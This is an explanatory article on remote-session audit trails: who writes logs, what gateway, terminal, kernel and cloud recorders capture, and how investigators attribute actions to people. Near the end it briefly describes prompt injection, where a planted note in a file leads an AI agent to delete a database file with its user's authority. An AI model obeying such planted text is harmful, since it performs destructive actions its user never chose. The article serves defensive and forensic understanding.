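# Audit Trails of Remote Sessions and the Trustworthiness of Logs Written by the Audited System

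## Remote sessions, logs and audit trails: the basic terms

An audit trail is a set of logs that an organisation keeps so that someone else can later reconstruct and check what people and programs did on its computers. Banks, hospitals, cloud companies and government agencies keep audit trails, which auditors and investigators read and courts admit as evidence. When someone works on a computer remotely, there is usually no witness, and the trail may be nearly the only evidence of what they did. The software that writes the trail very often runs on the machine the person was controlling, so someone with enough control over that machine also controls the record of their own actions. How far to trust such a record is an old problem in computer security, and the answer depends mostly on who controls the program that writes it and what the record is meant to prove.

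### Remote sessions

A remote session is a period in which a person or program operates a computer over a network, from login to logout. In the simplest form, a text terminal, an engineer types a command on a laptop, and the SSH (Secure Shell) protocol encrypts the keystrokes and carries them to a server. A program on the server called a shell reads the command, starts the program it names and sends back the output. In a remote desktop session, the server sends images of its screen and receives mouse movements and key presses.

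Work on a cloud service differs because there may be no single machine at the other end. An administrator uses a web page (the console), or a script sends requests directly to the provider's API, the interface through which other programs control the service. Each request, such as one to create a server or copy a database, carries a credential. The session is then a series of separate requests under one login, with no continuous screen or conversation to replay.

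The operator can be a person or an AI agent. An AI agent is a language model that a program, called the harness, runs in a loop and lets act through tools. Each tool call is a request from the model to run a command, query a service or change a file. The harness carries out these requests and usually logs them too.

Each user logs in under an account, which determines what the operating system allows them to do. An administrator account can install software, change settings and read other users' files; on Linux and other Unix-like systems, the most powerful account is called root. The operating system's core, the kernel, controls memory, disks and the network, and runs with hardware privileges that ordinary programs lack. To open a file, send data or start another program, an ordinary program must make a system call to the kernel. System calls are therefore a good place to monitor programs,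 since nearly everything a program does outside its own memory goes through one. But the kernel waives most of its permission checks for root, so a person logged in as root can generally stop the logging service, edit its files, or load new code into the kernel.

### Logs, audit trails and session recordings

*Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a log as a record of the events that occur within an organisation's computing assets. Each entry in a log describes one event, which can be any observable occurrence. Operating systems, applications and security software write logs, many of which serve purposes other than investigation, such as tuning a slow server.

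An audit trail consists of the same material as a log but has a different purpose. The glossary of NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, now in its fifth revision), a catalogue of safeguards for US federal systems, defines an audit trail as a chronological record that "reconstructs and examines" the activities around an event, from inception to result. Although the definition attributes this work to the record, an investigator does it, often from several logs that different programs wrote for different reasons on machines whose clocks disagree. One of the catalogue's controls therefore calls for a system-wide trail in which the time stamps from different components agree to within a stated tolerance. The glossary also defines an audit as an independent review, so the intended reader is someone other than the person whose actions are in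 question.

A session recording is a replayable capture of a remote session's screen, text or keystrokes. Where a log entry might show that a user opened a file, a recording could show the user scrolling to one row and copying it. NIST treats recording as a separate control, called session audit, which organisations add to event logging. Because recording slows systems down and exposes private information, NIST tells organisations to consult lawyers and to switch it on only in well-defined situations, such as when they suspect a specific individual. SIMP's *Session Audit* describes much broader use. SIMP is an open-source framework that configures Linux machines to meet security requirements. Every machine under the framework gets a recorder, which by default captures interactive sessions under privileged accounts.

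An audit trail should show who did what, when, from where and with what result. NIST lists six things a record must establish: the type of event, when it occurred, where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any individuals, subjects or objects associated with it. In a log entry, these become a time stamp, network addresses, a user or process identifier, a success or failure flag and perhaps a file name. The list does not include why someone acted, and "who" is usually recorded as the identifier of an account or a running program, from which somebody still has to infer a person.

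### Recording points and writers

One action can leave traces in several places, called recording points. Suppose a contractor working from home connects through a company gateway to a database server, deletes a table of customer records, and then deletes the backup, which is stored with a cloud provider. Software on the contractor's laptop may record the typed command. The gateway, an intermediate machine that remote sessions must pass through (also called a bastion or jump host), can record the whole session. On the server, the kernel can log the system calls the database program used to change its files, and the database program can log the delete command itself. The cloud provider logs the request to delete the backup.

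The kernel, database and gateway logs each provide different evidence. The kernel's log shows writes to files with uninformative names and doesn't mention customers. The database's log identifies the table but omits the three mistyped attempts before it. The gateway's log includes those attempts, but if the contractor scheduled a script to run an hour after logout, it records only the scheduling, not the script's effects. Logs also become less detailed when a request passes from one organisation to another. NIST observes that often only the initial system records the individual's identity, while later systems record only that the request came from someone authorised.

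The writer of a log is the software that creates the entries, together with whoever controls that software. In the example, the contractor controls the writer on the laptop, the employer's network staff control the one on the gateway, and the cloud provider controls its own. Control of the two writers on the database server depends on the contractor's account. If the account has root access, the contractor controls both, and some of the evidence of the deletion comes from the person who did it.

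NIST has a control for storing audit records on a physically different system, so that an intruder who takes over the audited machine does not get its records too. This protects entries that have already been sent, but the compromised machine can still send false ones afterward.

### Where the requirements came from

In the 1960s, time-sharing put many users' programs and data into one computer's memory at once, and the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share such machines. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the Air Force, concluded that the operating systems of the day could not withstand a deliberate attack by a user. They contained 100,000 instructions or more, and much of that code ran with unlimited privileges, so a flaw almost anywhere could give a user control of the whole machine.

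Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor. Every time a running program tries to use data, another program or a device, this mechanism checks whether the user behind the program is allowed to do so. Its implementation must be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough that analysis and tests can establish that it is correct.

These are conditions for granting access, but a log writer has to meet much the same ones. If a program can act without invoking the writer, entries will be missing. If a user can tamper with the writer, that user can shape the entries. If nobody can check the writer's code, nobody can be sure that its entries describe what happened. The reference monitor depends on the user having been correctly identified. Anderson left that to a separate access control mechanism, which had to defend against masquerading.

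The US Department of Defense (1985) turned these ideas into grades for commercial products in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after its cover. One of its six fundamental requirements is accountability, which means that a system must keep and protect audit information so that someone can trace actions affecting security to the responsible party. Products in class C2, the third-lowest grade, or above needed an audit trail giving the date and time, the user, the type of event and its success or failure, plus the origin of each login, a list that has hardly changed in forty years. The Department also held that identification is useless without authentication, meaning some proof, such as a password, that the user is who the account name suggests.

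In the Orange Book, Anderson's mechanism became the "trusted computing base", all the hardware and software on which a system's security depends. In many products this included most or all of the operating system. The Department of Defense accepted that such a base could be too large or complex to meet the third condition fully, and limited those products to the lower grades. Today's general-purpose operating systems run to tens of millions of lines of code and fall further short of the condition.

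Two years later, the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987) placed the log writer inside the trusted computing base. The writer was therefore part of the audited machine, protected from ordinary users but not from administrators. Among the unavoidable risks, the guide describes a security administrator who stops the auditing, corrupts files for personal benefit, or enters the system disguised as another user. Its remedies mostly concern personnel. Management should run background checks and separate the auditor's job from the administrator's, or give one person the authority to turn auditing off and another the authority to turn it back on. Write-once storage prevents anyone from erasing what it already holds, but the guide notes that an intruder could still alter audit data in memory before it reached the device, and could still write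 spurious messages to it.

The current NIST catalogue likewise warns that privileged users who are themselves subject to audit may inhibit auditing or modify audit records, and it calls for organisations to restrict control of logging to a subset of those users. Its non-repudiation control requires "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed a given action, which is a much stronger requirement than a user name in a log file. Digital signatures are one of the suggested ways to meet it.

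Not every system has to meet all these requirements. FedRAMP authorises cloud services for US federal use, and its *Audit and Accountability (AU)* marks which controls apply to each of three classes of service. The rules on record content and the basic duty to protect audit information apply to all three. Separate storage, cryptographic protection and non-repudiation apply only to Class D, which has the longest list of controls, and session audit applies to none. These controls therefore allow a Class B or Class C service to keep its logs on the machine they describe.

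### Four properties of a record

People who ask whether a log is reliable may mean any of four properties. Attribution links a recorded action to the person or program responsible for it. Completeness means that every event that should have an entry has one. Integrity means that nobody has changed, removed or reordered the entries since they were written. Truth applies to a single entry and means that the event it describes happened.

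An invented entry makes the differences easier to see:

`2026-03-04T02:17:09Z host=pay1 user=mlopez from=10.0.4.7 action=delete file=/payroll/march.csv result=success`

In words, at 02:17 UTC on 4 March the account mlopez, connected from the address 10.0.4.7, deleted the March payroll file on the server pay1.

Suppose the file did disappear at that moment and the log has no gaps or edits, but a colleague was using Lopez's unlocked laptop. The record is true and complete and has integrity, but an investigator who assumes "mlopez" means Lopez will accuse the wrong person.

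Or suppose Lopez copied the file to an outside address before deleting it, and the logging program dropped the entry for the copy because its disk was briefly full. Every surviving entry is true and unaltered, but the log omits the more serious act. In the definition of completeness, the meaning of "should have" depends on which events the organisation chooses to log. NIST leaves each organisation to select the event types it logs and justify the selection, and accepts that logging every file access may burden a system too much. If the organisation never chose to log copying, its log is complete by its own rules but still doesn't show that the file was copied. The National Computer Security Center noted in 1987 that it is very hard to predict which events will turn out to matter.

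Integrity can also fail by itself. A friend of Lopez with root access changes 02:17 to 14:17 so that the deletion appears to have happened during office hours. The entry still names the right person and every event still has its entry, but the time is no longer the one the writer recorded.

Finally, suppose the payroll program writes "success" as soon as it sends the delete request, without waiting for the reply, and the disk rejects the request, so the payroll file is still there. Lopez did give the order, and nobody has touched the log since. A digital signature on that line would pass every check, because it exposes only changes made after signing.

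## What a session recording captures, and what it misses

For example, in a short, routine maintenance session, a technician with the account rkhan connects from home, through her employer's gateway, to a Linux server called files1. She types `sudo -s` and her password to become root, then runs a script named cleanup.sh. The script deletes a file, orders.db, and prints one line, "cleanup finished". She then runs a command that copies another file, customers.csv, to cloud storage that the company rents, and logs out. Several kinds of recorder could have been running during the session, and each would hold different evidence.

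### Recording at the gateway

SSH encrypts traffic, so a machine in the middle can relay it but can't read it. To record a session, a gateway must therefore be one end of the connection. Teleport, which makes access gateways, describes how its Recording Proxy Mode does this. The technician's SSH program connects to the gateway, which decrypts the traffic. The gateway then opens a second SSH connection to files1, using credentials that the technician's machine makes available, and relays data between the two connections while saving a copy.

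Teleport considers recording at the gateway less secure than recording on the server. An attacker with access to the gateway could read the decrypted traffic and the users' keys in its memory, whereas in Teleport's default mode the gateway handles only encrypted data. But the employer gets a record that root on files1 can't edit.

A gateway that only forwards encrypted traffic has no content to record. Session Manager, a remote access service from Amazon's cloud business AWS, can log commands and output for the shell sessions it runs. But it can't do so for sessions that use SSH or port forwarding (carrying another program's traffic inside the connection), according to AWS's *Enabling and disabling session logging*, because the service is then just a tunnel. Customers can still be notified when a user starts or stops a session.

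A reviewer who watches a replay may see much less than the gateway recorded. HashiCorp's *Session recording* documents Boundary, a gateway that saves all the data passing between user and server. A minute of simple typing takes about 20 kilobytes, and a session that moves 50 megabytes leaves a recording of about 50.1 megabytes. For viewing, Boundary converts terminal sessions into a text animation that plays in a browser. It doesn't convert file transfers or forwarded ports, so their data exist only in the raw recording. If a user sends a single command with the connection instead of opening a shell, the replay omits the command, though it may show the output. The replay also omits some settings that the user's machine sends, including ones that determine which program a command name refers to.

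In HashiCorp's Boundary, administrators turn on recording for each target. The gateway writes the recording to its own disk during the session, then moves the file to external storage. If it can't access that storage, it cancels the session. HashiCorp acknowledges that whoever controls the storage can alter or delete recordings without going through Boundary. Okta's *Session recording* describes a similar gateway that signs its recordings, with new signing keys about every 24 hours, and puts the UTC time and the user's account in each file name.

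The gateway's recording of the maintenance session would contain the three commands as the technician typed them and the line "cleanup finished". It would not contain the text of cleanup.sh, which was already on the server, or the name orders.db, which never crossed the connection. The contents of customers.csv would also be missing, because the copy went straight from files1 to the cloud provider. If she had fetched the file to her laptop over the same SSH connection, all of it would have passed through the gateway.

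### Recording at the server's terminal

A terminal recorder runs on the server, between the user's terminal and the shell. One such recorder, tlog, starts in place of the user's normal shell. According to ManKier's *tlog-rec-session*, an online copy of its manual, tlog then starts the real shell on a pseudo-terminal (software that imitates a terminal) and can log keystrokes, output and changes in window size. The entries are structured text. They record timing to the millisecond, according to the project's page, Scribery's *Terminal I/O logger*, so playback reproduces the pauses.

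Sudo, the program that made the technician root, has its own recorder. Arch Linux's copy of the sudo manual lists five streams it can save: keystrokes, screen output, and the standard input, standard output and standard error that a command exchanges with files or other programs. A separate file holds the timings. Sudo (2022), the project behind the program, published a demonstration in which an administrator changes the password of an account called bla. The replay shows the prompts and a message confirming the change, but nothing the administrator typed at the prompts. Terminals normally print each typed character back to the screen, which is called echo, and programs switch echo off while someone enters a password. The input file, which the replay doesn't use, contained this:

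`passwd bla^Mblabla^Mblabla^M^D`

Each `^M` is the Enter key, and `blabla` is the new password.

An output recording has a gap wherever echo is off, while an input recording collects passwords. Red Hat's *Configuring session recording by using the CLI*, which covers tlog on the company's version of Linux, accepts the gap and leaves input recording off. An earlier Red Hat guide, *Recording sessions*, warns that turning it on captures every password in plain text. SIMP, however, tells its users that tlog doesn't record while echo is off. Both are probably right about their own settings, since with input recording off, unechoed typing produces no output for tlog to save. An investigator who finds a silent stretch in a recording needs to know how the recorder was configured that day. Recent versions of sudo offer a compromise by looking for password prompts in the screen output and recording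 asterisks in place of what the user types next.

The Linux kernel can record keystrokes as well. An administrator enables this for chosen users through a login module described in Linux-PAM's *pam_tty_audit(8)*. By default the kernel skips passwords typed with echo off, but it checks only the local terminal's settings. If the technician had connected from files1 to another machine and entered a password there, the kernel on files1 would have logged it. Every program she starts inherits the keystroke-logging setting, so if she restarts a background service, the kernel can log what other people type in that service.

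A recording of a terminal session captures what a script prints but not what it does. Sudo has an option, off by default, to log each program that a command starts. With that option on, sudo would log a script's call to rm, the standard deletion program. If the script were written in Python and deleted the file itself, there would be no second program to log.

Root controls all the recorders on the server. Red Hat concedes that this makes recordings of the root user unreliable for auditing, and root's sessions are the ones an auditor most needs. The same page begins by calling the recording "unchangeable", which is hard to reconcile with that limitation or with the default storage, which keeps recordings in memory and loses them when the machine restarts. Sudo can send its recordings to another machine during the session. According to Arch Linux's manual, sudo then won't run a command if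 it can't reach a log server, and it ends a running command if the connection fails, unless an administrator has set it to ignore such errors.

### Video of a remote desktop

Boundary records a remote desktop session, which has no single stream of text to save, by storing the traffic of Microsoft's Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP). An administrator can then export one connection as a video. If the technician had worked in windows and menus, the video might show her dragging orders.db to the recycle bin and the confirmation that appeared.

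To find a file name in an hour of video, a reviewer has to watch it or run text-recognition software. The session's traffic also travels in several channels, and HashiCorp notes that playback support differs between them. The stored recording can therefore contain data that the video doesn't show.

Terminal recorders can also miss activity in graphical sessions. Tlog doesn't record terminal windows that a user opens inside GNOME, a common Linux desktop. According to Red Hat, this is because all of those windows share one audit session identifier, the number tlog uses to tell sessions apart.

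### System calls and cloud requests

To learn what cleanup.sh did, an investigator needs a recorder that works at a lower level than the terminal. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method, intercepting system calls. Linux Audit, Linux's native tool, does this for security-relevant events. Because Linux Audit slows down under heavy load, newer tools use eBPF, a facility for running small, restricted programs inside the kernel. Many of these loggers queue entries and write them to disk a little later, and some lose entries when the load is high.

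Teleport's *Enhanced Session Recording for SSH with BPF* shows two example log entries. The first records a user's session starting curl, a program that fetches web pages, as process 5007 at 16:42:20.54. The second records process 5007 connecting to an outside address a hundredth of a second later, on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. Both entries carry the same session identifier and user name. Because each fact has its own field, other software can search the entries and raise alerts on them, which Teleport considers difficult with screen recordings. By default Teleport logs only commands and network connections, and an administrator has to enable logging of disk activity.

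A system-call log with the right rules would record which process asked to delete orders.db, which account it ran under, and whether the kernel carried out the request. It would also record that a process read customers.csv and then connected to the cloud provider. It wouldn't show that the process sent the file's contents, because the copying program encrypts the data before passing it to the kernel.

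Teleport cautions that session-based logging of this kind can also miss commands started by the system's background services, such as its schedulers. If cleanup.sh had scheduled the deletion for midnight, a log covering the whole machine would still contain it, but the investigator would have to link it to the technician's session. Teleport also lists details that the entries may lack, including a program's full path and the settings it inherited.

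CloudTrail is AWS's log of requests to its cloud services, and AWS suggests searching its history by action and time stamp. The root user on files1 has no control over a cloud provider's log, although the customer's cloud administrators choose much of what it records. An entry for the technician's upload could include the name of the stored object, the credential, the source address and the time. The log would not record the deletion of orders.db from the server's disk, because that involved no request to the provider.

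### Four records of the maintenance session

Suppose sudo was recording both input and output, the kernel's rules covered deletions, file reads and network connections, and the company had asked its cloud provider to log uploads. The table compares the resulting records.

| Recorder | What it would hold | Questions it answers alone | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Gateway account, client address, typed commands, screen text, timing | Which account connected, from where, and what appeared on the terminal? | What did the script do? Did the file reach the cloud? |
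| Sudo's input/output log | The account that ran sudo, the change to root, keystrokes and output of the root shell | Which server account became root, and what did its user type afterwards? | What happened inside the script? What happened before sudo started? |
| Kernel's system-call log | Processes, accounts and file names for the deletion and the read; the outgoing connection | Which process deleted orders.db, and did it succeed? Which process read customers.csv? | What did the technician see on the screen? What data left the server? |
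| Cloud provider's request log | Object name, credential, source address, time | Did an upload arrive, and under which credential? | Which process on the server sent it, and who was operating that process? |

The gateway recording and sudo's log overlap, but different programs write them. If a command appears in the gateway recording but not in sudo's log, the investigator knows that sudo's log is incomplete. Only the kernel's record contains direct evidence of the deletion, but it is stored on the machine where the technician had root access and could have altered it.

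An employer would probably want to know whether rkhan deleted orders.db and took customers.csv. To find out, the employer would need the kernel's log for the deletion, the provider's log for the upload, and the gateway's log to connect activity on the server to one person's login. The gateway's log is especially important when several technicians share a server account.

### Joining the records

The easiest way to join two records is by a shared identifier. Sudo logs each recorded command with a session ID, which is also the name of the directory where the recording is stored. The sample entry in tlog's documentation contains the user's login number, the host name, a process number, and an audit session number that the kernel assigns. An investigator can search the kernel's log for the same audit session number to find other events from that login. The number isn't unique across machines,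 so the search must include the host name too.

Teleport's eBPF tool instead uses control groups, a Linux mechanism for managing a set of processes together, to match events to sessions. When a session begins, Teleport places the session's process in a control group, and everything that process later starts belongs to the same group. The kernel attaches the group's number to each event, and Teleport uses the number to find the session and the user.

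These identifiers don't carry over from one system to another. The cloud provider's log of the upload contains no Linux process number, and the kernel on files1 doesn't record the gateway's session identifier, so the investigator has to match records by address and time. The server files1 connected to the provider at 14:03:10, and the provider logged an upload from files1's address at 14:03:11, so the two records presumably describe the same event. The match depends on accurate clocks. If files1's clock ran 90 seconds slow and a scheduled backup had uploaded something 90 seconds before the technician did, the investigator could pair her process with the backup's upload.

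Timestamp formats also cause errors. When sudo writes to a local file, it omits the year by default. The sample entry from Tlog records the same instant as 10:51:48 Eastern European Time and as a count of microseconds since 1970, which converts to 08:51:48 UTC. An investigator who matched the first time to a gateway recording stamped in UTC would be two hours off. Synchronised clocks don't prevent this error, so the investigator also has to convert the time zones.

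### Graphs of processes and files

Investigators can trace cause and effect between events on a single machine. *Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2005) presents BackTracker, a tool that starts from a suspicious file or process and works backward to everything that could have affected it. BackTracker logs system calls as a compromise. Application logs are easier to understand, but a privileged intruder can disable them. A log of every machine instruction would be complete but very hard to read.

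BackTracker stores each event as a dependency of one object on another. A file depends on any process that writes it, and a process depends on the process that created it and on any file it reads. File names are separate objects, because deleting or renaming a file changes a directory but not the file's data. BackTracker orders events with a counter that increases with each one, so it doesn't need an accurate clock on a single machine.

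Applied to the maintenance session, a simplified log might read:

1. An editor, running under a colleague's account, writes cleanup.sh.
2. The login service creates rkhan's shell.
3. That shell creates a root shell.
4. The root shell creates process P.
5. P reads cleanup.sh.
6. P removes the name orders.db.
7. The root shell creates process Q.
8. Q reads customers.csv.
9. Q sends data to the cloud provider.

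The investigator starts with the missing name orders.db, and the algorithm reads the log from the end. It skips events 9, 8 and 7 because they had no effect on that name. Event 6 did, so the algorithm adds P to the graph with a time limit of 6, which means that only things that affected P before event 6 matter. Event 5 adds cleanup.sh, and event 4 adds the root shell. Events 3 and 2 lead back to rkhan's login. Event 1 adds the editor, because it changed cleanup.sh before P read the script. The algorithm would ignore a later edit to cleanup.sh because it would fall outside the time limit.

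The finished graph has two branches, one ending at rkhan's login and the other at a colleague who edited the script. Neither the gateway recording nor sudo's would have revealed the second branch, which could change who has to explain the loss of orders.db. But the graph shows only what could have influenced the deletion. The investigator needs earlier versions of the file to find out whether the colleague wrote the deletion command or only corrected a comment.

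King and Chen tested the tool on real attacks against honeypots, machines they had set up for intruders to break into. In one attack in March 2003, they noticed an unfamiliar process and used the graph to trace it back through a downloaded program and a command shell to the web server through which the intruder had got in. Under a demanding workload, the logging slowed the machine by 9% and produced 1.2 gigabytes of data a day.

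Researchers now call such a structure a provenance graph. Its usual weakness is dependency explosion, in which a search backward from one event returns a huge number of possible causes. According to *ProGQL* (2025), a paper on software for querying these graphs, this happens because the tools rely mainly on order in time, so they treat any earlier input to a process as a possible cause of any later output.

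Long-running programs are the worst case. Suppose a file server handles 1,000 requests one at a time, reading one file and sending one reply for each. The kernel's log doesn't record which file went into which reply, so a tool designed not to miss any real link connects each reply to every file read up to that point. The first reply has one possible source and the last has 1,000, which makes 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 = 500,500 possible links, of which only 1,000 are real. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) reports that graphs built from audit logs can exceed a million edges, many of them routine system activity.

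One remedy is to divide a long-running program's work into units, such as single requests, and to link inputs only to outputs in the same unit. This can require changes to the program. *HADES* (2024), a paper on attacks against Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts across a network, instead divides activity by logon session. This removes false links between machines as well as within them. In the maintenance session, it would separate rkhan's work from everything else on files1, but it wouldn't separate two things she did during the same login.

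### How well investigators reconstruct events

There appear to be few measurements of how accurately people reconstruct events from session recordings. The vendors describe how to play, pause and search a recording, but give no figures for how often a reviewer notices a particular action or how long that takes.

The nearest evidence comes from *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted with the security team of an internet company that serves billions of users. Based on a questionnaire filled in by ten practitioners on the team, the paper reports that an analyst needs 10 to 20 minutes to investigate a serious alert. That figure is weak evidence, partly because nobody timed the analysts. The form's middle option for investigation time was 10 to 30 minutes, while 10 to 20 was an option for time saved by the researchers' new tool, so the two answers may have been mixed up.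 The respondents also checked the tool's results daily as part of their jobs. They named broken chains of events, adjusting queries and analysing logs as the main difficulties.

The paper has much firmer numbers for software. Its tool, SherAgent, uses a language model to query system logs and trace an alert back to the point where the attacker got in. Li and colleagues tested it on 175 alerts with known entry points, 125 of which had gaps in the logs. DepImpact, an earlier tool that follows only recorded links, found the entry point in all 50 cases with complete logs and in none of those with gaps. Across runs, SherAgent found it in 48 to 50 of the complete cases and 110 to 113 of those with gaps.

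SherAgent fills gaps in the logs by inference, much as a human analyst would. In one case, a Python program contacted a malicious address, but the logs didn't show which script Python was running. SherAgent found the script's name in the text of a command, inferred that someone had renamed it from a document file, and traced that document to a downloaded archive. It labels such links potential correlations. Investigators who use the results should keep that label, because the links are inferred from names rather than recorded.

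For another 25 alerts, the logs didn't contain the answer. The company's previous language-model tool still named an entry point for 17 to 22 of them, and SherAgent did so for two or three. Li and colleagues had picked these cases because the older tool failed on them, so the comparison favors SherAgent, but both tools sometimes produced a confident account of an intrusion from logs that couldn't support one. The most common cause of SherAgent's wrong results, accounting for 61.8% of them, was that the company had already deleted the relevant logs under its retention rules.

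The researchers labelled each test case with the answer to be treated as correct, and three of the company's analysts checked the labels and settled disagreements by vote. The study did not measure how often such analysts are wrong when they review an ordinary set of recordings in the time a working day allows.

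## Attribution: from a log entry to the person or program behind it

The kernel's log on files1 can show that a process with root's permissions deleted orders.db. To conclude that the technician meant to delete it, an investigator must link the log entry to an account, the account to the credential (a password, key or token) that opened it, the credential to the person who used it, and that person's actions to their intent. Each link rests on different evidence, and the uncertainty accumulates. If each of the first three links is 95% likely to be correct and their errors are independent, the investigator will name the right person about 86% of the time.

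### From the entry to an account

Every Linux process has a user identifier, a number that determines its permissions. When rkhan ran `sudo -s`, her new shell got root's identifier, 0. If the kernel recorded only that number, her later actions would look the same as those of any other administrator who had become root.

Linux gives each process a login identifier, which appears in logs as `auid`, in addition to its user identifier. According to Linux-PAM's *pam_loginuid(8)*, a login module sets the login identifier when someone enters the machine through a program such as the SSH service. Every process in the session inherits it, and it stays the same when the user becomes root, as the Linux vendor SUSE explains in *Understanding Linux audit*. *Tracking Linux UIDs across process creation* (2016) demonstrates this with user 1000 running sudo. The user identifier changes to 0, but the login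 identifier remains 1000, even in another shell started from the root shell.

In simplified form, the kernel's entry for the deletion might read:

`auid=1204 uid=0 ses=311 pid=4821 success=yes name="orders.db"`

The process had root's permissions (`uid=0`), but it descended from a login to rkhan's account (1204). The audit session number, `ses=311`, distinguishes that login from any others the account had open at the time. An investigator could identify her session even if five administrators were working as root on files1 that afternoon.

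This works only if people log in under their own accounts. On the Linux audit mailing list, Steve Grubb, who wrote the login module, advised administrators to forbid direct logins as root because they share that account. In SUSE's sample log, for example, the login identifier changes from 4294967295, which means "not set", to 0 because the user connected directly as root. The entry shows the address the user connected from, but not which administrator it was.

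Configuration mistakes can also break the link. The login module must not run when a user invokes sudo, because it would replace the original number with the new account's. The Launchpad bug report *PAM misconfiguration for auditd results in audit trail loss* describes Linux distributions, including Ubuntu, that made this mistake by adding the module to a shared configuration file. SUSE also warns against renumbering accounts. If the employer later gave 1204 to a new hire, the old entries would seem to describe that person's work.

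An administrator may be able to change the login identifier. The Linux kernel's *Audit Login UID* states that a process with a particular audit privilege, which root normally has, can overwrite the identifier unless someone has turned on a setting that makes it immutable. When kernel developers argued about that setting in 2013, Grubb wanted the identifier permanently fixed because it would then be "tamper-proof" and stand up better in court. Paris (2013), replying in *audit feature to set loginuid immutable*, called the claim false because the same privilege lets an administrator turn auditing off. Paris also objected that some administrators start login services by hand, for instance inside containers (isolated environments that share one kernel). Such a service inherits the administrator's identifier, and if nobody can change it, users can't log in.

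Paris was right that fixing the number doesn't make the log tamper-proof. But an administrator who switches to a colleague's number leaves evidence against that colleague, whereas turning auditing off leaves a gap in the log. The kernel logs the change of number, so an investigator can discover the switch if that entry survives.

### From the account to a person

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's rules for logging in to US government services. An authenticator is something a user controls and uses to prove a claim to an account, such as a password or a hardware key. An account can have several authenticators, and NIST requires the provider to keep a record of each one, including the date and time it was added. NIST also recommends recording the network address or device involved.

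Those records matter because an intruder who gets into an account may add their own key, and later logins with that key would pass every check. NIST requires the provider to notify the account holder of a new authenticator through a separate channel, so the holder can object. The user name in the log doesn't show which authenticator opened rkhan's session or when someone added it, so an investigator should find out both.

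A successful login establishes that someone controlled the authenticator. NIST defines three levels of assurance for this. The lowest accepts a single factor, such as a password. The middle level requires two different factors, and the highest also requires a cryptographic key that nobody can export from its device. Higher levels make credentials harder to steal but do little to stop users from lending them. Temoshok and colleagues say the levels are not meant to prevent deliberate sharing, and that very few technical controls can detect it. If rkhan gives a colleague her password and reads out the code on her phone, all four records of the maintenance session will be the same as if rkhan had done the work.

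Tying an account to a named person requires a separate process, identity proofing, in which someone checks, for example, a passport when the account is created. The US government's *mapping of sp800 53 ia to sp 800 63* distinguishes proofing, which establishes that the user is a specific physical person, from authentication, which gives confidence that the user is the same one as last time. A careful investigator also looks for evidence from outside the login system, such as the client address in the gateway's log or a door-badge record. The investigator must also rule out other people who could have acted through the account. That possibility became central in the British Post Office's Horizon cases because support staff had remote access.

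### What a signature proves

Non-repudiation, the strongest claim anyone makes about the link between a record and a person, means that someone who took an action cannot credibly deny it. NIST's guidance on its non-repudiation control, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AU-10 Non-repudiation*, addresses authors who deny writing a document and senders who deny sending a message.

*Risks of PKI* (Ellison and Schneier, 2000) explains where the idea of non-repudiation comes from. Suppose Alice and Bob share a secret key, and each message carries a check value that only a holder of the key can compute. Bob receives "Pay Bob $1,000,000" with a correct value. He knows he didn't compute it, so Alice must have. But he can't prove this to a judge, because he could have computed it himself. A digital signature solves this problem because Alice signs with a private key that Bob doesn't have,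 and both Bob and the judge can check the signature with her public key.

If the signature scheme is sound, a valid signature proves that some person or program applied that private key to exactly that message. Attributing the signature to Alice also requires that the public key is really hers, that nobody else could have used her private key, and that her computer signed the message she saw. Ellison and Schneier describe how malicious software can defeat the last two conditions, either by stealing the key or by waiting until Alice approves a signature with her fingerprint and then signing a different message. Keeping the key in tamper-resistant hardware prevents theft, but malicious software can still use the key to sign a message Alice didn't see.

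The distinction affects who has to prove what. Where the law presumes that a key's owner made the signature, Alice has to prove that she didn't, which may be impossible if the malicious software has since deleted itself. Slaw's *the myth of non repudiation* (2012), a legal commentary, attributes the stronger claim to engineers and marketing staff at signature vendors, and reports that some designers represented it with a single bit in the signature's coding. Such a bit can record how someone intended a key to be used, but not who was at the keyboard.

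The same limit applies to the maintenance session. If rkhan logs in with an SSH key, the signature the server checks shows only that whoever connected could use her key. Someone else could have used her unlocked laptop, or malware on it could have opened the session.

### From the act to the intention

Suppose the first three links hold and rkhan ran cleanup.sh herself. She may have known that it would delete orders.db, or she may have assumed from its name that it was harmless. If she displayed the script before running it, the gateway's recording will show that, and it would be fairly strong evidence that she knew. Otherwise the investigator needs work orders, messages and interviews, and has to ask the same questions of the colleague who edited the script.

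Attribution is harder still when a program chooses which commands to run. If rkhan tells an AI agent on her laptop to free some disk space on files1, and the agent connects with her SSH key and deletes orders.db, the login identifier is still 1204 and the gateway still records her account. Every entry is correct about the account and the credential, but she neither typed the command nor chose it.

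*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and distinguishes the human who asks for a task, the organisation that configures the agent, the main agent that plans the work, any sub-agents it starts, and the services that carry out the requests. To attribute an action, an investigator needs to know whose authority the agent was using, for what task, and who had passed that authority to whom.

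In prompt injection, an agent reads text that contains instructions and follows them. A note in a file on files1 might tell any agent that reads it to delete orders.db. rkhan's agent would do so with rkhan's authority, although the intention came from whoever wrote the note. An investigator could find this out only from a record of what the agent had read.

### Tracing an agent from the outside

In rkhan's case the employer knows which account to start from, but an outsider whose server an agent attacks may not. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for agents that use a language model hosted by a vendor such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The victim sees the requests, their source addresses and the damage, but can't tell which vendor supplied the model or which customer ran the agent. The vendor logs each call to the model under a customer's account,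 but doesn't see what the agent's software then does to other people's machines. Neither has an efficient way to match its records with the other's. For example, the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face was attributed only when that company's investigation connected with OpenAI's.

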